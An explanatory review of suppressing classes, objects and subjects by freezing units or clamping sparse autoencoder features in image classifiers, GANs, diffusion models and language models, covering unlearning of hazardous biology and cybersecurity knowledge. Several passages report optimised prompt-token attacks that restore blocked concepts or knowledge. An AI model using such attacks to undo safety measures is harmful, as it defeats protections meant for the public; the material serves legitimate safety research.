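The digit classifier from the 2019 paper by Meyes and colleagues shows how varied the damage can be. Before they removed anything, it classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. It had no biases, so cutting all the connections into a unit had the same effect as freezing that unit at zero.

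| Unit removed from the first hidden layer | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points, and 6 and 8 lost about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | mainly affected 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | mainly affected 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect |

Unit 19 comes closest to being a unit for a single digit, the 1. But only about 11% of the test images show a 1, so the 11.6-point fall in accuracy from switching it off must include errors on other digits. No unit in the table can be switched off to remove just one digit, which isn't surprising when ten classes share 20 units.

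Removing units also improved accuracy on some digits. The largest gain from removing a single unit was on digit 5, after unit 3 was removed. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when each was removed alone. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training leads the network to misclassify a few images of one digit in exchange for classifying many more images of the others correctly, and that removing a unit can partly reverse this trade-off.

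The logits suggest how such a gain can arise. A unit may have a negative weight to one class, so that its activity lowers that class's logit. Freezing the unit at zero removes this effect, and the network picks the class more often, sometimes correctly and perhaps sometimes not. Without unit 3, the network misread about an additional quarter of all digits. If it labelled many of these as 5, accuracy on fives could rise without the network becoming any better at recognising them. To check this, we would again need to know how often the network labels other digits as 5.

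### Class-linked neurons in an audio model

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for class-specific neurons in a sound model in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* The model was a Vision Transformer, an architecture originally designed for images, trained on unlabeled recordings. A simple classifier on top of it then sorted sounds into classes.

For each of the model's 36,864 neurons, the researchers recorded how often it was active for each class. They rescaled these frequencies to sum to one and calculated their entropy, which is low when a few classes account for most of the activity. From the neurons with the lowest entropy, they kept those that were active most often for a particular class. Unlike the selectivity index, this method readily finds neurons that two or three classes share.

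Such sharing often reflected how the recordings sounded more than how they were labelled. In a comparison of two collections of recordings, neurons for coughs in one overlapped more with neurons for dogs in the other than with its neurons for coughs. Neurons for trains overlapped with those for wind, probably because wind is audible in many recordings of trains.

Setting 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech to zero lowered accuracy on both emotions, with only minor changes elsewhere. Doing the same to 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. The shared neurons evidently help with both emotions, perhaps because both involve excited speech, so freezing them is a poor way to remove anger alone.

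The result was different with music. The model recognised every classical and jazz recording in the test, and Kawamura and colleagues removed 26 neurons that those two genres shared. They report that the model then did better on country and pop, while removing random neurons changed nothing. They suggest that the model had relied too heavily on the shared neurons. If it had been mistaking some country and pop songs for classical or jazz, the freeze lowered f for classical and jazz. Testing only classical and jazz recordings would not have shown the improvement.

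### Sparse autoencoder features instead of units

If units mix several concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be cleaner targets. Two recent studies of image classifiers got very different results.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used a network that sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the 768 activations at each position in the network's last stage as 8,192 features. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent visible things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each of three features, the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all came from a single family, such as the Boeing 747, so these three looked highly class-specific.

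Setting a feature to zero at every position in the image barely changed the output. The logit for the correct family fell by 0.098 on average, relative to passing the activations through the SAE unchanged. Its lead over the closest rival shrank by 0.113, which reduces the odds of the correct answer against that rival by about a tenth. No prediction changed, even though Sharma tested each feature on the images where it was most active. The Boeing 747 feature had the largest effect, lowering the logit by only 0.237.

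Blurring the part of the image around the feature's strongest response had a much larger effect than zeroing the feature. It lowered the correct logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions. When Sharma blurred a random region of the same size, 4.5% of predictions changed. The features had therefore responded to parts of the image that the network relied on. But blurring a region removes everything in it, while zeroing one feature leaves intact all the other features that respond to the same region.

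Like a selective unit, an SAE feature can respond to only one class and still be unnecessary for recognising it. The experiment doesn't rule out removing a class through SAE features, though, because Sharma chose these eight for their variety and removed them one at a time. Removing a group of related features might have had a much larger effect.

In *SALVE* (December 2025), Flovik chose features to suppress in order to remove a class. The main classifier was ResNet-18, trained to tell apart ten very different classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. An SAE on the layer just before the logits found one dominant feature for each class. Suppressing the "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes changed little. The same approach worked on a Vision Transformer and on CIFAR-100, though with more side effects on CIFAR-100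 because its classes shared more features.

Flovik edits weights instead of activations, but the effect is close to freezing. Let c_j be the strength with which the chosen feature contributes to unit j. The edit multiplies every weight from unit j to the logits by

max(0, 1 − α|c_j|),

where α sets the strength. The factor is the same for every class, so the result is the same as shrinking the unit's activation by that factor. Once α reaches 1/|c_j|, the factor is zero, and the edit is exactly equivalent to freezing the unit at zero.

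This is much cruder than setting the feature to zero. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4, the feature has a value of 2, and c_j is 0.5. The feature accounts for 1 of the 4. Setting the feature to zero leaves the unit at 3, but Flovik's edit with α = 2 reduces it to 0, which also removes the 3 that came from elsewhere. That probably helps explain why one feature was enough to suppress a class here but not in the aircraft network. The easier set of classes probably helped too, since a church has less in common with a golf ball than one airliner has with another.

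As Flovik increased the suppression strength α, accuracy on churches stayed steady at first and then fell sharply. Other classes followed the same pattern at different strengths, so no single setting would suit them all. For each image, Flovik calculates the α at which the correct class's logit, excluding the bias, reaches zero. This is a useful measure of how much the class depends on the feature, but the prediction can change at a different α. It can change earlier if another class's logit overtakes the correct one, or later if all the other logits are below zero.

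At least one feature was shared between classes, responding to tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which have other recognisable parts such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly when the feature was suppressed and fell when it was strengthened. The network had apparently learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chain saw.

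### Adding a vector instead

Flovik also compared the edit with steering, which adds a vector along the direction of the unwanted feature. Like the edit, steering brought the target class close to zero accuracy with few side effects. It can work at this layer because the activations feed straight into the logits. Adding a vector v to the activations adds Wv to the logits, where W holds the weights between the two. Each logit therefore changes by a fixed number, whatever the image, and if the number for "church" is low enough compared with the others, the network will rarely answer "church". Changing the output biases could produce exactly the same result.

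For digits, a natural choice of v would be the average activations for zeros minus the average activations for sixes. Adding v in the last hidden layer would typically favour 0 over 6, but it would also change the scores of the other eight digits. The network might still classify a clear 8 correctly but misclassify an untidy 8 that looked a little like a 0. If v were added in an earlier layer, its effect on the logits would vary from image to image, because it would pass through nonlinear functions first.

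## Can freezing units stop an image generator from drawing something?

Freezing units can make an image generator draw much less of an object, but it seldom removes the object from every picture. In a generator of church scenes, freezing 20 units at zero removed about half of the tree area and left the buildings intact. In a generator of conference rooms, the same approach removed most of the people but only shrank the tables and chairs. In newer generators, which work from written descriptions, attempts to block objects through SAE features have often spoiled the rest of the picture too.

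### From random numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, training adjusts the generator's weights to make its pictures harder to tell from real ones. The photographs don't need labels, and after training only the generator is needed to produce pictures.

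The best-known freezing experiments used a design called Progressive GAN. Each generator was trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as kitchens or churches. Its input is a list of 512 random numbers, and each new list gives a new picture. The first layers turn the list into 512 feature maps with 4 × 4 positions each, and later layers keep doubling the resolution until the last one produces a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels.

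A classifier's units respond to an existing picture, whereas a generator's units are active before there is any picture. Bau and colleagues, whose 2020 paper also includes the ski-resort classifier, give the example of a generator unit whose activity marks where lampshades will appear. The unit is part of the calculation that draws the lampshades, and it can't be detecting them because they haven't been drawn yet.

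A unit can be active wherever an object appears without causing the generator to draw that object. For example, a unit that is active wherever there are trees might only draw the shade beneath them, so freezing it would remove the shade and leave the trees. The only way to find out is to force the unit off and see whether the trees disappear.

An image generator's outputs are pixel colours, and no single output stands for "tree", so output masking can't be used here. Someone could discard every finished picture that contains a tree, but that is conditioning, which gives a different set of pictures than an intervention would.

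### Finding the units that draw an object

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split the generator at one layer. The later layers receive only that layer's activations, so these must contain the information that determines whether a tree appears and where. They wanted to know whether a few units carry this information.

They first matched units to objects using the same kind of overlap score as in the ski-resort study, this time comparing a unit's feature map with the objects in the finished picture. For each unit and object, they chose the activation threshold that was most informative about where the object was. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

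Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and from the tenth layer onward most units matched materials, edges or colours. The main experiments therefore used layer 4, which has 512 units. Many of these have no obvious meaning. When people described the image patches that most activated each unit in a generator of living-room images, at least half of the people agreed on a word for only 201 of the 512.

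The next step was to force a set of units off or on. "Off" means freezing them at zero. "On" means freezing each one at a constant k, its average activation at places where the object appears. The average causal effect compares the two results:

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the pictures drawn with the units forced on and off, s is the share of a picture that shows the object, and E is an average over many random pictures and positions. Bau and colleagues also divide the difference by the object's usual share, so that effects on rare and common objects can be compared. Suppose trees usually cover 20% of a picture, 50% with a set of units forced on, and 5% with the set forced off. The difference is 45 percentage points, and dividing by 20% gives an effect of 2.25.

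This number combines how well the units add trees when turned on with how well they remove trees when turned off, and only removal matters for suppression. Another set of units might give 62% when on and 17% when off, which is also a difference of 45 points. Turning off the first set removes three quarters of the trees, while turning off the second removes only 15%. For the removal experiments, Bau and colleagues therefore report the share of the object's pixels that disappeared.

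They still had to decide which units to put in the set. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to test, so they replaced the yes-or-no choice with a number α_u between 0 and 1 for each unit. Forcing off multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α_u, and forcing on moves it a fraction α_u of the way to k. They then adjusted all the α values by gradient descent to minimize

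−δ + λ‖α‖,

where the second term penalises using many units and λ sets the size of the penalty. The starting values came from the overlap scores. At the end, they kept the 20 largest values and set the rest to zero.

Training on random positions would have provided little information about rare objects. In a church scene, most positions are sky, grass or trees, where no door will appear regardless of the door units' values. Half of the training positions therefore already showed the object, and the other half were positions where it was absent but would have appeared if every unit had been forced on.

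The procedure chooses units for the combined effect of adding and removing, so the 20 it finds may not be the best for removal alone. This is a true freeze because the same 20 units are used for every picture without adjustment.

### What disappeared

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues chose tree units by overlap score alone. Freezing the 20 highest-scoring units at zero in the church generator removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 random pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, the buildings stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

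With its tree units off, the generator drew walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed more of the scene than it needed for the original picture. The remaining activations must at least have determined what would replace the tree. But the hidden windows need not have existed in finished form, since later layers might have worked them out from the surrounding building once the tree units were off.

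A result of 53.3% is poor for someone who wants no trees at all, and it doesn't measure how many pictures were free of trees. The figure would be about the same if half the pictures lost all their trees or if every tree lost half its area. A test of suppression should also count the pictures in which the object still appears.

Freezing worked better on visual flaws. In *GAN Dissection*, the researchers spent about ten minutes looking at the pictures that most activated each unit and picking out 20 units associated with obvious distortions. They then froze those units at zero and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. On pictures that strongly activated the 20 units, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while freezing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the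 original 72.4% of the time.

### Why tables and chairs stayed

In the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues chose a separate set of 20 units for each of five objects. Freezing the sets for people, curtains and windows removed most of the pixels showing those objects. Freezing the sets for tables and chairs made those objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were harder to remove from other scenes, and in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the altered generator put a similar-looking object, such as a painting, where the window had been.

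*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same work, concludes that tables and chairs lack "a simple causal encoding". Both papers propose that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Chairs define a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the training photographs would rarely have shown conference rooms without chairs or bedrooms without windows.

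Windows are harder to remove from some scenes than from others, which supports this idea. If the difficulty came from how windows look, it should be the same everywhere. A plausible explanation is that the discriminator learned during training to reject conference rooms without chairs, so the later layers never had to complete such a picture. When someone freezes the chair units, the rest of the layer still represents a conference room, and the later layers may use that information to add chairs.

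Experiments with doors show that the surroundings affect how later layers process a change. When the researchers forced 20 door units on at one position in the church generator, a door appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window. Its size and style suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door, although its effect on the activations grew with each layer up to layer 12. Since the surroundings can prevent a door from being added, they might also prevent a chair from being removed, but the door experiments don't test that.

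Redundancy could also explain these results. Each experiment froze 20 units, regardless of how many helped to draw the object, so other units may have kept drawing it. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in layer 3 matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator, 65 units in layer 4 matched sofas. Freezing 20 units would leave at least 11 table units and 45 sofa units active. This doesn't prove that spare units kept the conference tables in place, because the counts come from other generators and a unit that matches an object doesn't always help to draw it.

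One unit in the 2020 paper's kitchen generator was highly active in pictures with large windows, and a threshold on its activation could identify those pictures with 78.2% accuracy. But the generator often drew windows without activating that unit at all, and Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could be drawing them.

The two explanations predict different results as more units are frozen. If redundancy is the full explanation, tables should disappear once all the table units are frozen. If later layers rebuild tables from their surroundings, some tables should survive, or the whole image should degrade before they disappear. In the tree experiments, freezing more units kept removing more trees. Measuring the same curve for tables and chairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

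The explanations may also be connected. Training may lead a generator to devote more units to an object that appears in almost every photograph, so objects that define a scene may end up with the most redundancy. To separate the two explanations, someone could train several generators on conference rooms, vary the share of photographs that contain tables, and count the table units in each generator. Bau and colleagues based their proposal on what bedrooms and conference rooms are usually like and did not report how removal varied with an object's frequency. Tables did shrink, which suggests that defining a scene makes an object harder to remove but not impossible. On the published evidence, redundancy is at least as good an explanation as theirs.

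### Blocking objects in diffusion models

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The same network runs at every step, taking the current noisy picture and a written prompt as input. Cross-attention layers let each position in the network's feature maps use information from the prompt. A freeze usually acts at every step, rather than on a single pass as in a GAN, and any trace of the unwanted object that it misses at one step can become sharper at the next.

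Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion, a widely used model. The block's output has 16 × 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each, and the autoencoder handles each position separately. To find the features for a concept such as "horse", they took each feature's share of the total average activation on horse pictures and subtracted its share on all other pictures. They selected an average of about two features for each object in the benchmark.

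They did not freeze these features at a constant. Whenever a chosen feature z exceeded its overall average, they replaced it with

z′ = γ μ z,

where μ is the feature's average on pictures of the concept and γ is a negative number. If μ is 2 and γ is −1, a value of 3 becomes −6 and a value of 4 becomes −8. Freezing at zero would turn both into 0. The method therefore pushes hardest against the concept where the concept is strongest, and it gives features negative values that the autoencoder itself never produces.

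The tests used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles, and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on them. Each prompt names one object and one style. An object counts as blocked if a classifier doesn't recognise it in pictures whose prompts named it. By this measure, Cywiński and Deja blocked 84.2% of the unwanted objects. The classifier still recognised 90.1% of the other objects, but only 76.8% of the styles. Blocking styles worked much better. They blocked 96.8% of the unwanted styles, and the classifier still recognised about 98% of other styles and objects.

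In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tried to give each concept its own feature. They continued training an ordinary sparse autoencoder, using labels taken from the prompts. A new term in the training objective made one assigned feature respond strongly whenever its concept was present, and another discouraged object features and style features from rising and falling together. To block a concept, they applied the same negative scaling as before, but only to its assigned feature. This also shortened tuning. Finding a good strength took 7 trials per object, while SAeUron needed 210 to find both the strength and the number of features.

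SAEmnesia blocked 94.7% of the unwanted objects, compared with 87.2% for SAeUron when Cassano and colleagues reran it, and did less harm to other objects and styles. With nine objects blocked at once, SAEmnesia still suppressed 92.4% of them, but average accuracy on everything else fell to 60.9%. Similar concepts, such as cats and dogs, still interfered with each other. The training objective separates objects from styles but doesn't separate one object from another.

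Methods that retrain some of the model's weights are strong alternatives. One of them, SalUn, blocked 86.9% of the objects in the same benchmark while keeping 96.4% of the other objects and 99.6% of the styles recognisable. With an SAE method, though, an operator can detach the SAE and get the original model back exactly.

### Damage that the benchmark missed

The benchmark counts a picture as a success if the classifier doesn't detect the unwanted object, even if it detects nothing else, so a picture full of coloured smears would pass.

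In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check generated pictures for visible distortions. It found them in 57% of the pictures made with SAeUron's intervention and 49.8% of those made with SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% without any intervention. For birds, the SAeUron figure was 98%. Three of the five researchers had worked on SAEmnesia, so they were also criticising their own method.

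The automatic judge was probably too lenient. On a sample of 150 pictures, it found distortions in 39.5% of those from SAEmnesia, while a majority of 18 people found distortions in 90.7%. People found none in the pictures from the unaltered model, where the automatic judge had reported distortions in 10%.

The cause seems to be that later layers received activations they had never learned to handle. At a typical strength setting, about 28% of the activation values under either method fell outside the range the model normally produces. The overall size of the activations at a position, usually around 100, sometimes reached 1,000. Weaker settings caused less distortion but left parts of the object visible. SAEmnesia used a gentler setting for its example pictures than for its benchmark scores, with the intervention active only during the last 25 steps to reduce distortions.

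Cassano and colleagues then used the same SAE features just to locate the object. Wherever a concept's feature was unusually active, they replaced all the activations there and at neighboring positions with those from a randomly chosen position where the concept was absent. For a horse in a field, this might mean copying activations from the grass or sky. The replacements came from the same picture at the same step, so the model itself had produced each set of activations.

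| Method | Unwanted objects blocked | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Pictures with distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, rerun | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron's features with replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia's features with replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |

Replacement blocked almost as many objects with far fewer distortions, so most of the blocking didn't depend on ruining the picture. The improvement in style recognition suggests that the distortions had also hidden the style. When people compared the two versions of SAEmnesia and preferred one, they chose replacement 95.5% of the time, although they rated both pictures bad in about a fifth of all comparisons. With SAeUron's features, though, replacement left the share of distorted pictures at 31.4% for pictures of humans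 and reduced it only from 56.9% to 52.9% for pictures of dogs.

This criticism applies most directly to large negative multipliers. Freezing a feature at zero is a smaller change, so it would probably distort the picture less, but the results with weak settings suggest it would also leave more of the object in it.

The benchmark may also make blocking look easier than it is. On SDXL Turbo, a newer model that was not fine-tuned on the benchmark's pictures, an SAE intervention blocked only 13.9% of the objects while distorting 61% of the pictures. Replacement cut the distortions to 8% but blocked only 14.4% of the objects. The autoencoder was also different, so the lack of fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the weaker blocking.

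Altered prompts bring back some of what these methods block. One standard attack adds five tokens to the prompt and optimises them to make the object reappear. Cywiński and Deja reported that SAeUron lost little under this attack. When Cassano and colleagues ran it on the benchmark's objects, the share that SAeUron blocked fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, and SAEmnesia's fell from 97.6% to 57.5%. Replacement didn't solve this problem, as only 28.3% and 56.2% were still blocked after the attack.

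*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains an SAE so that different concepts activate different patterns of features. *PEAK* (2026) also uses SAE features to erase concepts from diffusion models. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) let classes share features and propose removing only the features unique to the unwanted class. This should preserve what that class has in common with others, but their main tests used the internal representations of an image-recognition model, so they don't show whether a generator's pictures would stay free of distortions.

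## Can clamping features keep a language model off a subject?

Clamping SAE features can make a small language model fail most test questions on a subject, but it usually weakens the model's other abilities too. In the first careful comparison, clamping removed about as much knowledge as a fine-tuning method but lowered unrelated test scores more. Later versions clamp only when they detect the subject, and much of their success may come from the detection. One system from 2026 detects the subject and answers "I don't know" without clamping any features.

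### What the clamp does to a layer

To keep a language model off a subject, an operator looks for SAE features that are active in texts about it and quiet in other texts. At each token, the operator encodes a layer's activations h, sets those features to a fixed value c, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error. If only feature i changes, from zᵢ to c, the result is

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the feature's direction. Everything else in the layer stays as it was. Leaving out the error would do a lot of damage by itself. When Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, replaced the activations of a small chat model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and clamped nothing, the model's average loss on web text rose by 0.89. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the true next token only about 41%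 of the probability it had given before.

### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues wanted to remove hazardous biology knowledge from gemma-2b-it, a Google chat model with about two billion parameters. They tested the model on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. It answered 44% correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right under all 24 orderings of the four options. Some guesswork remained, since the model also picked the right option for 39 of the 172 when the question was missing.

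Their main example was feature 9163 in the ninth of the model's 18 layers, which responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The correct answer was A.

| Value of the clamp | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with over 99% probability |
| −5 | almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A loses probability to C |
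| about −20 | C, with over 99% probability |

Scores on unrelated subjects did not drop until the clamp went beyond −30. Farrell and colleagues then tried randomly chosen features that were also active on this question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only the biology features changed it with few side effects.

They concluded that clamping to zero is ineffective and that the value has to be negative, although the detailed evidence for this comes from one feature and one question. Setting a single feature to zero also had little effect on Sharma's aircraft classifier. By the formula above, if a feature's value at some token is 8, a clamp at 0 moves the activations 8 units along the feature's direction, and a clamp at −20 moves them 28 units. The clamp at 0 removes the feature's contribution, while the clamp at −20 also pushes the layer towards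 a state that ordinary text may never produce, because the autoencoder's features don't take negative values.

With the clamp at −20, the model gave C as high a probability as it had given A. A model without the relevant knowledge would spread its probability over the four options and get about 6 of the 24 orderings right. The clamped model got 5 right, but on other questions and with other features the number ranged from 0 to 22. Farrell and colleagues point out that destroying knowledge and replacing it with something false are different outcomes, and they leave open which is easier or better. Neither is quite the same as keeping a model off a subject, because a model that fails every question about bats can still write pages about them.

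The tests for side effects covered American history, geography, computer science, human ageing and ordinary web text, but not harmless biology, where we'd expect clamping a feature that responds to natural selection to do the most damage. Goyal and Daumé observe that steering evaluations seldom check for damage to behaviour close to the target.

### Many features at once

Clamping a single feature affects the answers to only some of the questions, so for the newer gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues chose many features at once. They counted how often each feature was active in texts on hazardous biology and in Wikipedia articles, discarded those active on more than about 1% of Wikipedia tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they were active in the biology texts. Then they clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 at values from −1 to −100.

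Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method. RMU trains some of the model's weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations along a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. Both methods could lower WMDP-Bio accuracy to about the same level. At that level, clamping lowered scores on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, though it seemed to raise the loss on web text less. Clamping 10 features raised that loss less than clamping 20 or 50. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to change a great deal before clamping could compete with RMU.

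Their clamp sets a feature to −20 only at tokens where the feature is active and leaves it at zero everywhere else, so it is not quite a freeze in the strict sense. A strict freeze would hold the feature at −20 at every token of every text, including text unrelated to the subject.

### Clamping only when the subject comes up

Clamping token by token still causes false alarms, because a feature can be active in a harmless passage. For example, a feature for the spread of viruses might activate on a sentence about a viral video. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) calls the older rule static because it ignores the context around the token, and argues that a context-dependent clamp can work where the static one fell short.

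Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tested two clamping rules on gemma-2-2b without chat training. They chose features by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology instead of with Wikipedia, which should help preserve the model's knowledge of harmless biology. They had noticed that features are seldom exactly zero, so a rule triggered by any positive value is triggered too often. Their first rule, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold. Their second, Refusal Clamp, applies when any of ten features passes the threshold. It then sets a different feature, which an automatic labelling system had linked to refusal, to −500.

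| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Accuracy on other subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

The combined score uses only performance above the 25% expected from guessing. It is the share of that performance that the model kept on the other subjects multiplied by the share that it lost on WMDP-Bio, so a perfect method would score 1.

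Khoriaty and colleagues say that their approach preserves safe knowledge better than constant clamping does, but their results table has no row for constant clamping, so it does not show this. The closest comparison in the table is between Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp. Moving from the first to the second lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the unwanted subject and by 1.7 points on the other subjects. The combined score rose, but an operator who cares most about the other subjects would prefer Clamp Prime. RMU did not lower accuracy on those subjects.

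### How much of the work does the detector do?

With Refusal Clamp, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell almost to chance, even though turning a refusal feature far down should make the model refuse less if the feature's label is right. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the model by adding an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, it produced gibberish. I think the most likely explanation is that the ten watched features detect the subject, and a push of size 500 in almost any direction then ruins the answer.

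Farrell and colleagues had already tested this idea on their own method. They kept the biology features as triggers, but each time one was active they clamped a random feature instead. In gemma-2-2b-it this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more, so the direction of the change mattered. In the older gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as those of the biology features. Whether direction matters may depend on the model and autoencoder.

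*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a system that monitors features instead of clamping them. ARIA computes SAE features while the model writes and tracks how often each has been active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a score. ARIA leaves the model alone unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case it replaces the reply with "I don't know".

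They also prove what such a system can achieve. Let ε_f be the share of cases on the unwanted subject that the detector misses, and ε_r the share of other cases in which it raises a false alarm. If the intervention never leaks anything once it starts, then

average leakage ≤ ε_f × L_max and average harm ≤ ε_r × U_max,

where L_max and U_max are the worst leak and the worst harm possible in a single case. A detector that misses 2% and raises false alarms on 1% therefore leaks at most 2% of the worst case and does at most 1% of the worst harm.

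If a conditional clamp and a fixed reply use the same detector, both let through whatever the detector misses. The clamp may also let through some of what the detector catches, because the model keeps answering. The clamp therefore can't suppress the subject better than the fixed reply does. Its only possible advantages are doing less harm after a false alarm and letting the model say something useful about the harmless side of the subject, and it has neither if it makes the model produce gibberish.

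ARIA cut a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 32.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell by half a point. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model also fell to 0% and lost 1.4 points on general knowledge. These zeros are less impressive than they look, because "I don't know" never counts as a correct option, whereas a model that had forgotten the subject would still guess right about a quarter of the time. Several of the fine-tuning methods in the comparison ended at 25% to 28%, close to guessing, though most of them reduced general knowledge more than ARIA did.

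Cybersecurity is also easy to tell apart from general knowledge. On a test where the blocked and allowed questions were all about invented authors, the Gemma model's word overlap with the correct answers fell only from 37.1% to 28.6% for the blocked authors. "I don't know" shares few words with a real answer, so the detector must have missed many of those questions. On a related test with the reasoning model, ARIA blocked nearly everything. Phrasing unrelated to the subject caused some of the false alarms. One feature in the detector responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the training examples for the unwanted subject.

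If detection accounts for most of the effect, an SAE may not be the best tool for that either. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods recognise 500 concepts in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An SAE feature chosen by its label scored 0.695. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words. The best score, 0.942, came from subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The word counter may have benefited from quirks in the texts, which another language model wrote. ARIA combines many features, so its detector may do better than any single feature.

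### Text that falls apart

Multiple-choice tests require only a one-letter answer, so they can't show whether a model still writes properly. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed or amplified features in three small models as the models wrote whole passages. They used steering rather than clamping, adding a fixed amount along a feature's direction at every token. But clamping a feature to a large negative value pushes the model in the same direction as suppressing it by steering, so it carries similar risks.

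One experiment tested features for philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left unrelated tasks intact, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing all three together kept the recipe's format but replaced parts of its content with meaningless codes like "Vc. 100+". When explaining a car engine, the model got stuck repeating "high-pressure".

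These codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed about equally hard in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 texts, but caused more looping and other obvious breakdown, in 8% to 54% of texts. The strength of the suppression explains part of the damage. Suppressing only the philosophy feature, but twice as hard, distorted the layer about as much as suppressing all three, and produced codes in 1 of 90 texts, which is too few to rule out a similar rate. On a Llama model, suppressing one feature hard enough reduced the variety of words as much as suppressing three.

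A single feature rarely represents a whole subject, so blocking a subject usually means clamping several features at once. An operator who clamps ten features one at a time and finds no harm still doesn't know what happens when all ten are clamped together.

Such damage is also easy to miss. Researchers often check steered text with simple rules that flag loops and very short outputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these rules detected no breakdown even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. The blocked-object benchmark for image generators similarly counted smeared pictures as successes.

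### Features that do something other than their labels suggest

People usually label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. The label describes when the feature is active, but turning the feature down may not remove what those passages have in common.

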